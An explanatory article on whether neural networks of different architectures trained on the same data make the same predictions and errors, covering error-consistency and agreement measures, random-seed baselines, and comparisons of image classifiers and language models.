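# Do different neural network architectures trained on the same data behave alike?

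## The claim that the dataset, not the architecture, determines behavior

Behavioral convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to give the same outputs, including the same wrong outputs, on the same inputs. Many practitioners expect it of any networks trained on the same data, whatever their architecture. James Betker stated this view in a short, much-quoted blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), drawing on almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He wrote that nearly every model with enough weights and training time ends up at the same point if the dataset is the same. On this view, behavior depends on the dataset and "nothing else", and the architecture is only a means of using computing power to approximate the data.

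The post makes two claims concrete enough to test. The first is that large convolutional image generators produce the same images as transformer generators. The second is that autoregressive sampling, which builds an image piece by piece with each piece depending on the earlier ones, produces the same images as diffusion, which starts from noise and cleans it up. Betker bases these claims on experience, and the post includes no images, measurements or list of models and does not define "the same". Because the claims assume enough weights and training time, a defender can dismiss any observed difference by calling one of the models too small. Testing them therefore requires defining "enough" in advance, for example as equal accuracy, and then comparing individual outputs.

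### Architectures, weights and inductive bias

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture fixes which operations the network performs and how they connect. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those operations. The training data are the examples the network learns from, and the task is the loss, a formula for how badly the network does on them. The learning rule changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss.

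More than one rule fits any dataset. For example, the series 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each term doubles and with 14 if the gaps grow by two. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one such rule over another, and architecture is one source of that bias.

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and applies the same weights at every position, which favors local patterns that can appear anywhere. A recurrent network processes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and predicts from a running summary of the earlier tokens. Recurrent networks led language processing before the transformer, according to the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), but had trouble carrying information over long distances. A transformer uses attention to weigh the relevance of every earlier token at each step. The computation this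 requires grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models such as Mamba keep a running memory of fixed size, as recurrent networks do, but scale better than the older recurrent networks.

Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Strictly speaking, diffusion is a task and a sampling procedure rather than an architecture. The network that removes the noise can be a transformer or a U-Net, which is a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. Betker's comparison of convolutional and transformer generators therefore changes the architecture, while the comparison of autoregression and diffusion changes the task.

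### Why training should make models agree

The basic argument for convergence needs only the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a training corpus contains one context 1,000 times, followed by "tea" 700 times and by "coffee" 300 times. A model that gives "tea" the probability q and "coffee" the rest has an average loss on this context of

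−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.611. It is 0.693 for a model that gives the two words equal probability, and 0.765 for one that gives "tea" a probability of 0.9. Training therefore pushes q toward 0.7 from either side. The loss depends only on q, so it is the same whether the network computes q with filters, attention or a running memory.

The same holds for whole documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large corpus, as an attempt to match the probability distribution of the text. The best possible model matches it exactly, and any loss above the minimum measures how far a model's distribution is from the data's. Two models with almost no excess loss must therefore have similar distributions. They should also share mistakes. If "tea" in the example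 is a popular misconception and "coffee" is the truth, every well-trained model will repeat the misconception about seven times in ten.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a version of this claim for recurrent networks. It shows that minimizing the next-token loss yields a model whose output no test of bounded size can distinguish from the training text by more than a chosen margin ε. Each test examines a stretch of k tokens together with the text before it. If a test could distinguish the two, it could be used to reweight the model's outputs and lower the loss, and a slightly larger network could do this reweighting itself. So once a small increase in size no longer lowers the loss by much, no such test can exist. The network size required grows polynomially with k, the size of the test and 1/ε, and does not depend on the length of the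 document.

Two networks that both meet the guarantee can therefore differ by at most 2ε on any of these tests. This is a precise but limited form of convergence. It holds on average over prompts from the training distribution, and it assumes that training finds the minimum, which ordinary training methods do not ensure.

### Where the argument runs out

A context that never occurs in the corpus adds nothing to the loss, so a model can give "tea" a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 as the next word there and do equally well in training. The probability it gives depends on which other contexts it treats as similar, which is a matter of inductive bias. When a context occurs only once, the training loss by itself favors complete certainty about the word that followed, and models can differ in how close they come to that certainty.

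This restricts the argument more than the tea example suggests, because most long passages and nearly all photographs occur once or never. On a finite training set, the model with the lowest loss reproduces its training examples and gives everything else a probability of zero. A useful generator must give some probability to new examples, so its training loss is higher than that minimum. If different architectures agree on new inputs, then, the loss alone cannot explain it, and the likely reason is that they have similar inductive biases. Simon and colleagues draw that conclusion from diffusion experiments in which U-Nets and transformers turned the same noise into near-identical images.

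Two models can get the same share of birthdays wrong but give different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to learn each one separately. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for such facts that applies to any learning algorithm. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound doesn't determine which wrong date a model will give. When the researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Even two models with identical output probabilities could give different dates, because each answer is a random draw, so a fair comparison looks at the probabilities or holds the randomness fixed.

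Convergence also fails when a model cannot represent the pattern in the data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. One sentence about a woman and one about a man both end in "completely out of", and the right continuations are "her mind" and "his mind". The trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time no matter how much data it is trained on.

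Limited computation has a similar effect, because some documents are easier to generate in one order than another. Cao and Vempala consider documents that state a large number and then its prime factors. A program that can write the document in any order can pick the primes first and multiply them. An autoregressive model has to write the number first and then factor it, which is thought to be infeasible for large enough numbers. Predicting the next token and generating the whole document are equivalent tasks in principle, but not when computing power is limited. Betker's claim that autoregression and diffusion give the same results therefore cannot hold for every kind of data, though it may hold for photographs.

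Together, these points imply that different architectures should agree on inputs that are common in the training data. They may or may not agree on rare or novel inputs, and they should disagree where one of them lacks the capacity or training to fit the pattern.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that the training objective, by definition, does not determine how a model performs on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data, because the objective uses only in-distribution examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had already shown in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this matters in practice. They compare training to solving a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health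 records, they kept the design and the data constant and varied choices as small as the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights. The resulting models scored equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently on tests designed to probe them under changed conditions.

That finding makes it harder to attribute differences in behavior to architecture. If a new seed alone can change what a model does on unfamiliar inputs, a difference between a transformer and a convolutional network means little until someone compares it with the seed baseline, the difference between two transformers that differ only in seed.

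### Same score, same answers, same internals

People who say that two models are "the same" can mean that the models get the same score, give the same answer to each item, or represent the inputs the same way internally. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

Different architectures trained on the same data often score equally well. Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks and transformers reach similar accuracy on images when computing power, data and training recipe match. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that searched for better training sets for language models, tested whether its ranking of datasets depended on the architecture. The project retrained models with Mamba and with a different transformer design, resembling Google's Gemma. The datasets that had worked well for the original transformer tended to work well for these too. These results leave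 open whether the models get the same questions right, since two models can both score 80% on a test and miss different questions.

The dispute over architecture is about whether different models give the same answer to each item. Betker's "same images" is a claim of this kind. Such agreement matters most to someone who hopes that a second model will catch the first one's errors.

Internal likeness is similarity between networks' activations, the numbers that pass between their layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that models with different outputs must have different activations somewhere, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, but that models with similar outputs can still have quite different activations. They also warn that high agreement on a test set may only mean that the test was easy, and that out-of-distribution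 inputs tend to bring out differences.

In a small experiment, *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) compared the accuracy, predictions and internal representations of paired convolutional networks trained to read handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair began with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then went through the same further training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, with both networks above 97%. The two networks still disagreed on about 3% of predictions, and their internal representations remained measurably different. That disagreement is large relative to their error rates, since each network was wrong on only about 1.5% of the test images by the end of the main experiment, and networks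 this accurate have to agree on most images simply because both are right. All of these networks had the same architecture, so their training history alone produced the difference.

### Why deployed models cannot settle the question

One obvious way to test Betker's claim is to compare models that companies have already released. This requires no new training and can cover very large models, but the models usually differ in architecture, data, size and tuning all at once. *The Randomness Floor* (2026), which measured how far models' next-token probabilities depart from randomness, shows the difficulty. Three families of transformers gave nearly identical values despite substantial differences in their training data, while a Mamba-2 model averaged 0.670 on prompts with meaningful content, about twice the transformers' 0.338. The comparison cannot show how much of that gap comes from the architecture,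 because the Mamba-2 model was also smaller than the transformers and the four had no common training set. It therefore does not establish the reverse of Betker's claim, that architecture matters and data does not, even though the results seem to fit it.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) ran into the same problem with internal representations. Architectural family was a better predictor of how well two models' representations aligned than training organization or data source. The paper does not present this as decisive, because architecture and training objective are correlated with the data and tasks that developers choose. Companies also usually follow pretraining with stages, such as reinforcement learning, that no longer aim to match the distribution of the text, so the loss-minimum argument does not apply to the finished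 models. Shared pretraining data is therefore only one possible cause of correlated errors among commercial models.

A controlled comparison avoids much of this, because the researchers train the models themselves and change one factor at a time. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model (a modern recurrent design), all trained from scratch on the same collection of web text. The three used the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and had between 130 and 169 million weights. Each architecture was trained six times with different seeds, which provides the seed baseline. The drawback is that these models are tiny by current standards.

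Some released models allow a nearly controlled comparison at a more useful size. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) used a pure transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model, and a hybrid of attention and Mamba-2, all from the chip maker NVIDIA and with about 8 billion weights each. NVIDIA reports that all three were trained on the same data with the same settings for 3.5 trillion tokens. They also share a tokenizer. But the comparison has only one model per architecture, so differences between architectures can't be checked against differences between random seeds, and the study does not conclude that recurrence alone causes the differences it measured.

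## How similarity of behavior is measured

The simplest way to compare two models is to count how often they give the same answer, but this count mostly reflects accuracy. If two models are each right on 90% of a test and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the items (0.9 × 0.9), so they agree at least that often. At 50% accuracy, both would be right on only 25%.

### Error consistency

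Error consistency, written κ, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure how far two raters agree. The calculation first marks every answer as right or wrong. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of items on which the two models are both right or both wrong. The expected overlap, c_exp, is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. Models with accuracies p1 and p2 would then both be right with probability p1·p2 and both be wrong with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so

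c_exp = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

The overlap cannot exceed 1, so it can exceed chance by at most 1 − c_exp. Error consistency is the fraction of this possible excess that the models actually show:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Error consistency is 1 if two models miss exactly the same items, 0 if their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative if they overlap less.

Suppose two models are each 80% accurate, and on 88% of items they are either both right or both wrong. Then c_exp = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and κ = 0.20 / 0.32 = 0.625. Because their accuracies are equal, each model is the only one right on half of the remaining 12% of items. Both models are therefore right on 74% of items and both are wrong on 14%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 4%.

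Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ more intuitively by imagining that one model copies the other's result on some share of the items and is otherwise right or wrong at random, with the same accuracy. They prove that κ equals the share copied. In the example, copying on 62.5% of items and matching by chance on 68% of the rest gives the observed 88% agreement. Real models can get the same κ without copying. For instance, items that nearly any model would miss also raise κ, because the formula for c_exp treats all items as equally hard.

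The range of possible κ values depends on the two models' accuracies. If one model is right on 90% of items and the other on 60%, they must differ on at least 30% of items, so c_obs is at most 0.70. Since c_exp is 0.58, κ cannot exceed 0.12 / 0.42, or about 0.29, even if the stronger model misses only items that the weaker one also misses. Klein and colleagues also show that κ is always 0 when exactly one of the models is perfect, and undefined when both are. A low κ between a strong and a weak model may therefore reflect only their difference in accuracy. The measure is easiest to interpret when the models have similar accuracy on a test where neither is close to perfect.

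### Which wrong answer the models give

Two image classifiers that misclassify the same photographs have a κ of 1, even if one labels every misclassified dog a cat and the other labels it a fox. Betker's claim that models give the same outputs requires their wrong labels to match too.

One remedy is to count only the questions that both models answer wrongly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) computes the share of these questions on which the two models give the same wrong answer. If both models picked at random among the wrong options, they would agree with probability 1/(k − 1) on a question with k options, or one third when there are four options. When the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/(k − 1) over the questions. It was 0.127 on one leaderboard in the study, where most questions had ten options.

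This measure does not account for how often both models get the same question wrong. Two models that are both wrong on ten of a thousand questions can score as high as two that are both wrong on three hundred, so the measure works best alongside κ. The chance level also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one is a popular misconception and the others are absurd, even models with little in common will often choose the same wrong answer.

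Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of information with the models' answer probabilities in a single score called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. The probabilities matter because comparing only the chosen answers can exaggerate or hide differences between models. On a question with two options, models that give the first option probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 choose different answers, though their probabilities are almost identical. Models that give it 0.51 and 0.99 choose the same answer, though the second is far more confident.

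To compute CAPA, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and adds up these products over all the options. The sum is the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Its average over all questions is the observed agreement, a_obs. Let q1 and q2 be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and let m be the average of 1/(k − 1). The agreement expected by chance is then

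a_exp = q1·q2 + (1 − q1)(1 − q2)·m,

and the score is (a_obs − a_exp) / (1 − a_exp), as with κ. The factor m is there because two unrelated models that are both wrong will usually choose different wrong answers.

If the probabilities are unavailable, one can compute CAPA by giving the chosen answer a probability of 1. On four-option questions, the two models in the example give the same correct answer on 74% of items and the same wrong answer on 7%, so they agree on 81%. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, about 0.653, which gives a score of 0.45. This is lower than their κ of 0.625 because they choose different wrong answers on half of the items they both get wrong. With two options, there is only one wrong answer to choose, and Goel and colleagues show that this version of CAPA then equals error consistency.

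When the score is computed from probabilities, it also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose two identical models each give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on every two-option question. Their observed and expected agreement are both 0.68, so the score is 0, because answers drawn independently from the two models would be wrong on unrelated questions. A low score can therefore reflect low confidence rather than a difference between the models. Goel and colleagues designed the measure for multiple-choice questions and left comparing free text as an open problem. Generated images have no right answer, so studies of image generators instead score how similar pairs of images are.

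### The seed baseline

On any of these measures, a difference between two architectures counts as evidence about architecture only if it is larger than the difference between networks of the same architecture trained with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights, usually the order of the training examples, and often random changes to those examples, such as flipping an image.

In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues measured the baseline by training the same convolutional network ten times on each of several image datasets. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy stayed within a few tenths of a point of 76%, but two runs gave different answers on 15.2% of the test images. They could have disagreed on at most 48%, the sum of their error rates.

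The researchers also report disagreement separately for images that a run classified correctly and incorrectly, so the other measures can be calculated. When one ImageNet run was right, another disagreed, and was therefore wrong, 5.9% of the time. In a pair of runs, each was the only one to be right on about 4.5% of all images. That makes c_obs 0.911, c_exp 0.635 and κ about 0.76. The same calculation gives the last two columns for all three datasets below. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs.

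| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy | Runs give different answers | κ between runs | Same wrong answer when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 0.57 | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 0.57 | 45% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.0% | 15.2% | 0.76 | 68% |

Suppose that a convolutional network and a transformer have a κ of 0.70 on ImageNet. Two copies of this convolutional network reach only 0.76, so the difference in architecture can't explain the whole gap between 0.70 and 1. On CIFAR-100, a κ of 0.57 between different architectures would be no lower than the κ between two copies. This baseline κ between copies has to be measured on the same test and, ideally, with several seeds of each architecture, since one architecture may vary more between runs than the other.

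Very small changes are enough to produce this disagreement. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time in a small convolutional network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Pairs of runs disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images, whether the runs differed in starting weights, data order, random image changes or only tiny rounding differences in the graphics processor's software. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent had nearly the same effect. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a smaller effect from hardware alone. Their runs on graphics processors with identical starting weights and data order disagreed on 3.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 7.7% when the starting weights differed too.

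Language models vary between seeds as well. Summers and Dinneen's small recurrent models disagreed on about 17% of their top next-word predictions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five transformer sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Ordinary Cohen's kappa, applied to the multiple-choice answers themselves, peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. These values are not directly comparable with error consistency, which uses only whether each answer is right. Changing the seed also changed how the software cut and combined documents into training sequences, so the models saw the same text in different arrangements.

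Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can still give different answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on individual tasks, using five random seeds. Pairs of runs gave the same answer on 98% of items in a test of sentiment in film reviews, but on only 68% in COPA, which asks for the likelier of two causes or effects. Models with the same accuracies on COPA but independent errors would agree on about 60% of items.

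The seed baseline assumes that both models were trained on the same dataset. Training on a new sample from the same source can also change many predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained classifiers on random resamples of nine chemistry datasets. Accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points between runs, but 8.0% to 21.8% of the predicted labels changed. Averaging several networks trained on one sample with different seeds did not reliably reduce these changes. A seed baseline alone is therefore not enough for comparing architectures trained on different samples.

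In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared a standard convolutional network with other ImageNet models, all between 74% and 78% accurate. They measured the share of images that only one model of each pair got right. This share was smallest for the baseline, where only the starting weights differed. It was larger for different training settings, larger again for different architectures, and largest for different training objectives or datasets. Differences in accuracy cannot explain much of this pattern, because the models were about equally accurate. Some of the increase attributed to architecture may come from training settings, since researchers often adjust these to suit a new architecture.

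### Statistical uncertainty

A κ measured on a few hundred items is imprecise. Klein and colleagues estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a new test set of the same size from the original items, allowing repeats, and recompute κ each time. The middle 95% of these values forms the confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. For the two models in the example, it would run from roughly 0.53 to 0.72. They recommend using at least 1,000 items and an accuracy near 75%, and no higher than 90%. When accuracy is almost perfect, there are few errors to compare, and on small tests the bootstrapped values tend to be too low.

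These intervals undermine some published rankings. Klein and colleagues reanalyzed a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with human observers on distorted photographs. People still resembled one another more than the models resembled people. But every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbors in the ranking, so the data could not establish which of two adjacent models behaved more like people.

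Bootstrapping the test items does not capture variation between training seeds. With 50,000 test images, the interval for κ between one convolutional network and one transformer can be very narrow, but the κ for a second pair trained with new seeds could still fall outside it. Drawing conclusions about the architectures requires several trained models of each.

### Same errors, different methods

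Even a precise κ well above the baseline measures only how similarly two systems behave. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always return the same result. They conclude that making similar errors is necessary for two systems to share a strategy, but not sufficient. The seed results complicate the claim that similar errors are necessary, because networks whose starting weights differ by one rounding step end up disagreeing almost as often as networks with entirely different starting weights. Disagreement no greater than the seed baseline is therefore weak evidence that two architectures solve a task in different ways.

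## Image classifiers compared error by error

Image classifiers are a convenient way to test Betker's view because researchers have trained many architectures on the same 1.3 million labeled ImageNet photographs and published the results. One convolutional network has a seed baseline of about κ = 0.76 on ImageNet's test photographs.

### Ordinary photographs

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers (2,145 pairs) to find out why researchers could reuse the same test images for years without overfitting to them. On average, the models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the test images. Models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would have done so on 62%. These averages correspond to a κ of about 0.6 (0.23 / 0.38).

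The same researchers also had a program search for good architectures for CIFAR-10. Twenty architectures randomly chosen from the search averaged 96.8% accuracy, and pairs of them matched on 97.5% of images. Accuracy alone would produce a match on about 93.8%, so κ is again about 0.6. That is no lower than the 0.57 between two copies of one network in the CIFAR-10 seed experiment described earlier, so changing the architecture seems to have mattered no more than changing the seed. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments used different networks and this type of search only rearranges a fixed set of building blocks.

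Two models with different accuracies cannot make identical errors, but the more accurate one could still be right on every image the other gets right. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) examined this with 66 ImageNet models by counting the images that only the less accurate model of a pair classified correctly. The more accurate a model was, the fewer images it got wrong that weaker models got right.

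Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspected that this uniformity came from the narrow range of training methods in use. They compared ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, with other models of nearly equal accuracy, including some trained very differently. SimCLR learns from ImageNet without labels, by matching altered versions of the same photograph. CLIP and ALIGN learn to match images from the web with their accompanying text. The table shows some of the results, with κ calculated from the reported accuracies.

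| Model compared with ResNet-50 | Main difference | Images only one of the two gets right | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Seed | 8.5% | 0.76 |
| MobileNet-V2 | Architecture (convolutional) | 10.3% | 0.71 |
| Inception-V3 | Architecture (convolutional) | 12.7% | 0.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture (transformer) | 14.7% | 0.60 |
| SimCLR | Objective | 12.8% | 0.65 |
| CLIP-S | Objective and dataset | 16.9% | 0.54 |
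| ALIGN, without ImageNet training | Objective and dataset | 23.0% | 0.37 |

Of the other architectures, the transformer trained on ImageNet differed most from ResNet-50. But switching to some convolutional networks made no more difference than changing training settings such as the learning rate or the amount of regularization. Those settings alone produced differences of up to 11.3%, compared with 10.3% for MobileNet-V2.

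The models that differed most had both a new objective and a new dataset, so the differences can't be attributed to the dataset alone. More data of a similar kind may have little effect by itself. One transformer trained on labeled images from a larger version of ImageNet differed from ResNet-50 on 12.5% of images, fewer than the transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet did.

The new training methods also changed which classes a model was good at. CLIP did better on human-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature, whereas differences between architectures followed no such pattern. Combining ResNet-50's predictions with those of a less accurate version of CLIP (63.3%) raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. The rule that better models get right whatever weaker ones do therefore seems to depend on the models being trained in similar ways.

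### Line drawings, silhouettes and conflicting textures

Test photographs from ImageNet closely resemble the training photographs, which is where different architectures have most reason to agree. In the study that introduced error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues turned to less familiar images. They took sixteen ImageNet-trained convolutional networks from six families: AlexNet, VGG, SqueezeNet, DenseNet, Inception and ResNet. They compared the networks with ten human observers on three sets of images:

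- 160 edge images, which are line drawings that an edge detector makes from photographs
- 160 silhouettes, in which solid black fills the outline of the object
- 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant

People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of sixteen categories, such as car, dog or chair. To get comparable answers from the networks, the researchers averaged the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category. On cue-conflict images, they counted the shape's category as correct.

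On all three sets, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. Networks from the same family agreed more on average, but the highest κ, 0.793, was between networks from different families, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. These have 121 and 18 layers respectively, connected in different ways.

The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network modeled on the primate visual system. It led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how well they predict primate brain activity and behavior. On cue-conflict images, CORnet-S had a κ of 0.711 with ResNet-50, which has no recurrence. Its κ with human observers averaged 0.066, almost the same as ResNet-50's 0.068 and slightly below the 0.080 of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Pairs of people averaged 0.331. Despite its recurrence and brain-like design, CORnet-S made errors much like those of an ordinary convolutional network.

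Geirhos and colleagues found that agreement between networks and people was close to zero on edge and cue-conflict images, and concluded that the two very likely use different strategies. But much of this low agreement follows from the difference in accuracy, which limits how high κ can be. Klein and colleagues point out that in later experiments of this kind, people are closer to one another in accuracy than they are to networks. On edge images, people averaged 87% and the networks about 23%, so κ cannot exceed about 0.09 even if the networks miss every image that people miss. On cue-conflict images, the averages were about 78% and 18%, which limits κ to about 0.12, and ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half of that. The near-zero values reflect the networks' much higher error rates on these images, and are weak evidence that networks and people find different images hard.

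This problem does not affect the agreement among networks, because their accuracies were similar, but two others do. With only 160 edge images or silhouettes, the individual κ values are too imprecise to rank pairs of networks. The study also used a single trained copy of each network, so it did not measure how much copies trained from different random seeds agree on these unusual images. The values of 0.7 to 0.8 between networks are close to the 0.76 between copies on ordinary photographs, but copies might agree more or less than that on these images.

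### Changing the dataset or the architecture

A follow-up study by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, also varied the training data. It tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. On sketches, most models made highly consistent errors, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers and whether or not they had learned from labels. The researchers suggested that models with similar training data exploit the same shortcuts. They therefore predicted that a network would agree less with a copy of itself trained on very different data than with another architecture trained on the same data. They also predicted that it would agree more with a flexible architecture, which can learn any shortcut, than with a tightly constrained one.

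They tested both predictions with ResNet-50. To vary the data, they used a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of paintings so that texture no longer reveals the object. The flexible architecture was ViT-S, a transformer. The constrained one was BagNet-9, a convolutional network that classifies an image from patches nine pixels wide and ignores how the patches are arranged. The table shows each model's κ with the ordinary ResNet-50.

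| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketch | Stylized | Edge | Silhouette | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, stylized data | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S, same data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, same data | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions held on all five sets, though the margin was small for silhouettes in the first test and cue-conflict images in the second. The average κ was 0.66 for VGG-16 and 0.31 for the ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. Changing the training data therefore changed the errors much more than replacing one convolutional network with another.

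The same table shows that architecture matters as well as the dataset. BagNet-9 was trained on the same data as ResNet-50, but their average κ was only 0.28, slightly below that of the network trained on different data. The transformer averaged 0.53. It agreed with ResNet-50 less than VGG-16 did on every set, and the gap was large on edge images (0.41 against 0.68). Whether architecture or data has more influence depends on how much each is changed. Stylized-ImageNet is an extreme change of data, designed to remove a cue that ordinary networks rely on, and BagNet-9 is an extreme architecture. Training on two ordinary collections of photographs might produce a much smaller difference.

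Gaps in accuracy probably also exaggerate some of these differences. The stylized test images come from Stylized-ImageNet, so the network trained on that dataset has a large advantage on them. The resulting accuracy gap limits how high κ can be, which may account for much of the 0.09. BagNet-9 is likely to lose agreement because it is at a disadvantage on silhouettes, where small patches reveal little.

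Differences in training recipe can also look like effects of the architecture or the objective. Three versions of SimCLR performed much better on noisy and low-contrast images than other networks trained without labels, but this advantage disappeared in a comparison with ordinary labeled training that used the same random changes to the images. Most of the 52 models were ready-made and their recipes varied, so differences in recipe may also explain part of the gap between ResNet-50 and the transformer.

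Some models trained on much larger datasets differed from the main group. On sketches, the errors of CLIP, trained on 400 million images, and of a convolutional model trained on 940 million were much closer to people's. Dataset size alone does not explain this, because Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, had low error consistency with people even though it was more accurate than they were on the altered images overall. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method had poor accuracy on altered images, which suggests that the effect of a training objective depends on the architecture.

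### Decision trees and neural networks

These image models are all neural networks. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) compared a wider range of methods by training six models to predict house prices from a table of California housing data. Two were small neural networks, and two were ensembles of decision trees, which predict by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs. The other two were a linear regression and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input.

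Every pair of models had positively correlated errors, but the models formed two groups. Errors correlated strongly among the tree ensembles and the additive model, and they also correlated among the neural networks and the linear regression. The method therefore affected which houses a model valued inaccurately. The positive correlations are weaker evidence that shared training data produces shared errors, because any reasonable model will underestimate a house that is worth more than its recorded features suggest.

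A small test on CIFAR-10 separated the model types more clearly. Two tree ensembles had highly correlated errors, as did two simple neural networks and two convolutional networks, but the convolutional networks' errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models. The models learned from 2,000 images, and the researchers did not try to make them accurate. Even defenders of convergence would expect models with so little data and training to differ.

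### Newer vision and vision-language models

Recent studies confirm that models still make different errors from people. This includes vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. In *HumanVQA* (2026), the best match between a model and a group of people on 960 questions about images had a κ of about 0.4. The match between one participant and the rest reached 0.63 when participants knew what to look for. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared models with people on six tests of reading charts by correlating each model's results with the share of people who got each item right. On every test, all of the models fell far short of the agreement among people.

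Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that web-scale training data already contains familiar distortions such as blur, so they invented six stranger ones. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The best models they tested matched or outperformed the best of 19 human observers, so the gap between models and people is no longer just that models are less accurate.

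They also tested nine models pretrained on the same web collection, LAION-2B. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 percentage points on the new distortions, compared with about 10 on other out-of-distribution tests. Some of this spread may come from applying each distortion at five strengths, and the models differed in more than architecture. But if much of the spread is between models, shared pretraining data did not give them the same errors.

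The other 2020 finding, that networks agree closely with one another, has less support from recent studies. HumanVQA and the chart-reading study compare models with people, and commercial vision-language models rarely share a known training set. The evidence that transformers and convolutional networks trained on the same images make similar errors still comes mainly from 2021, and that work also showed that transformers agreed less with ResNet-50 than another convolutional network did.

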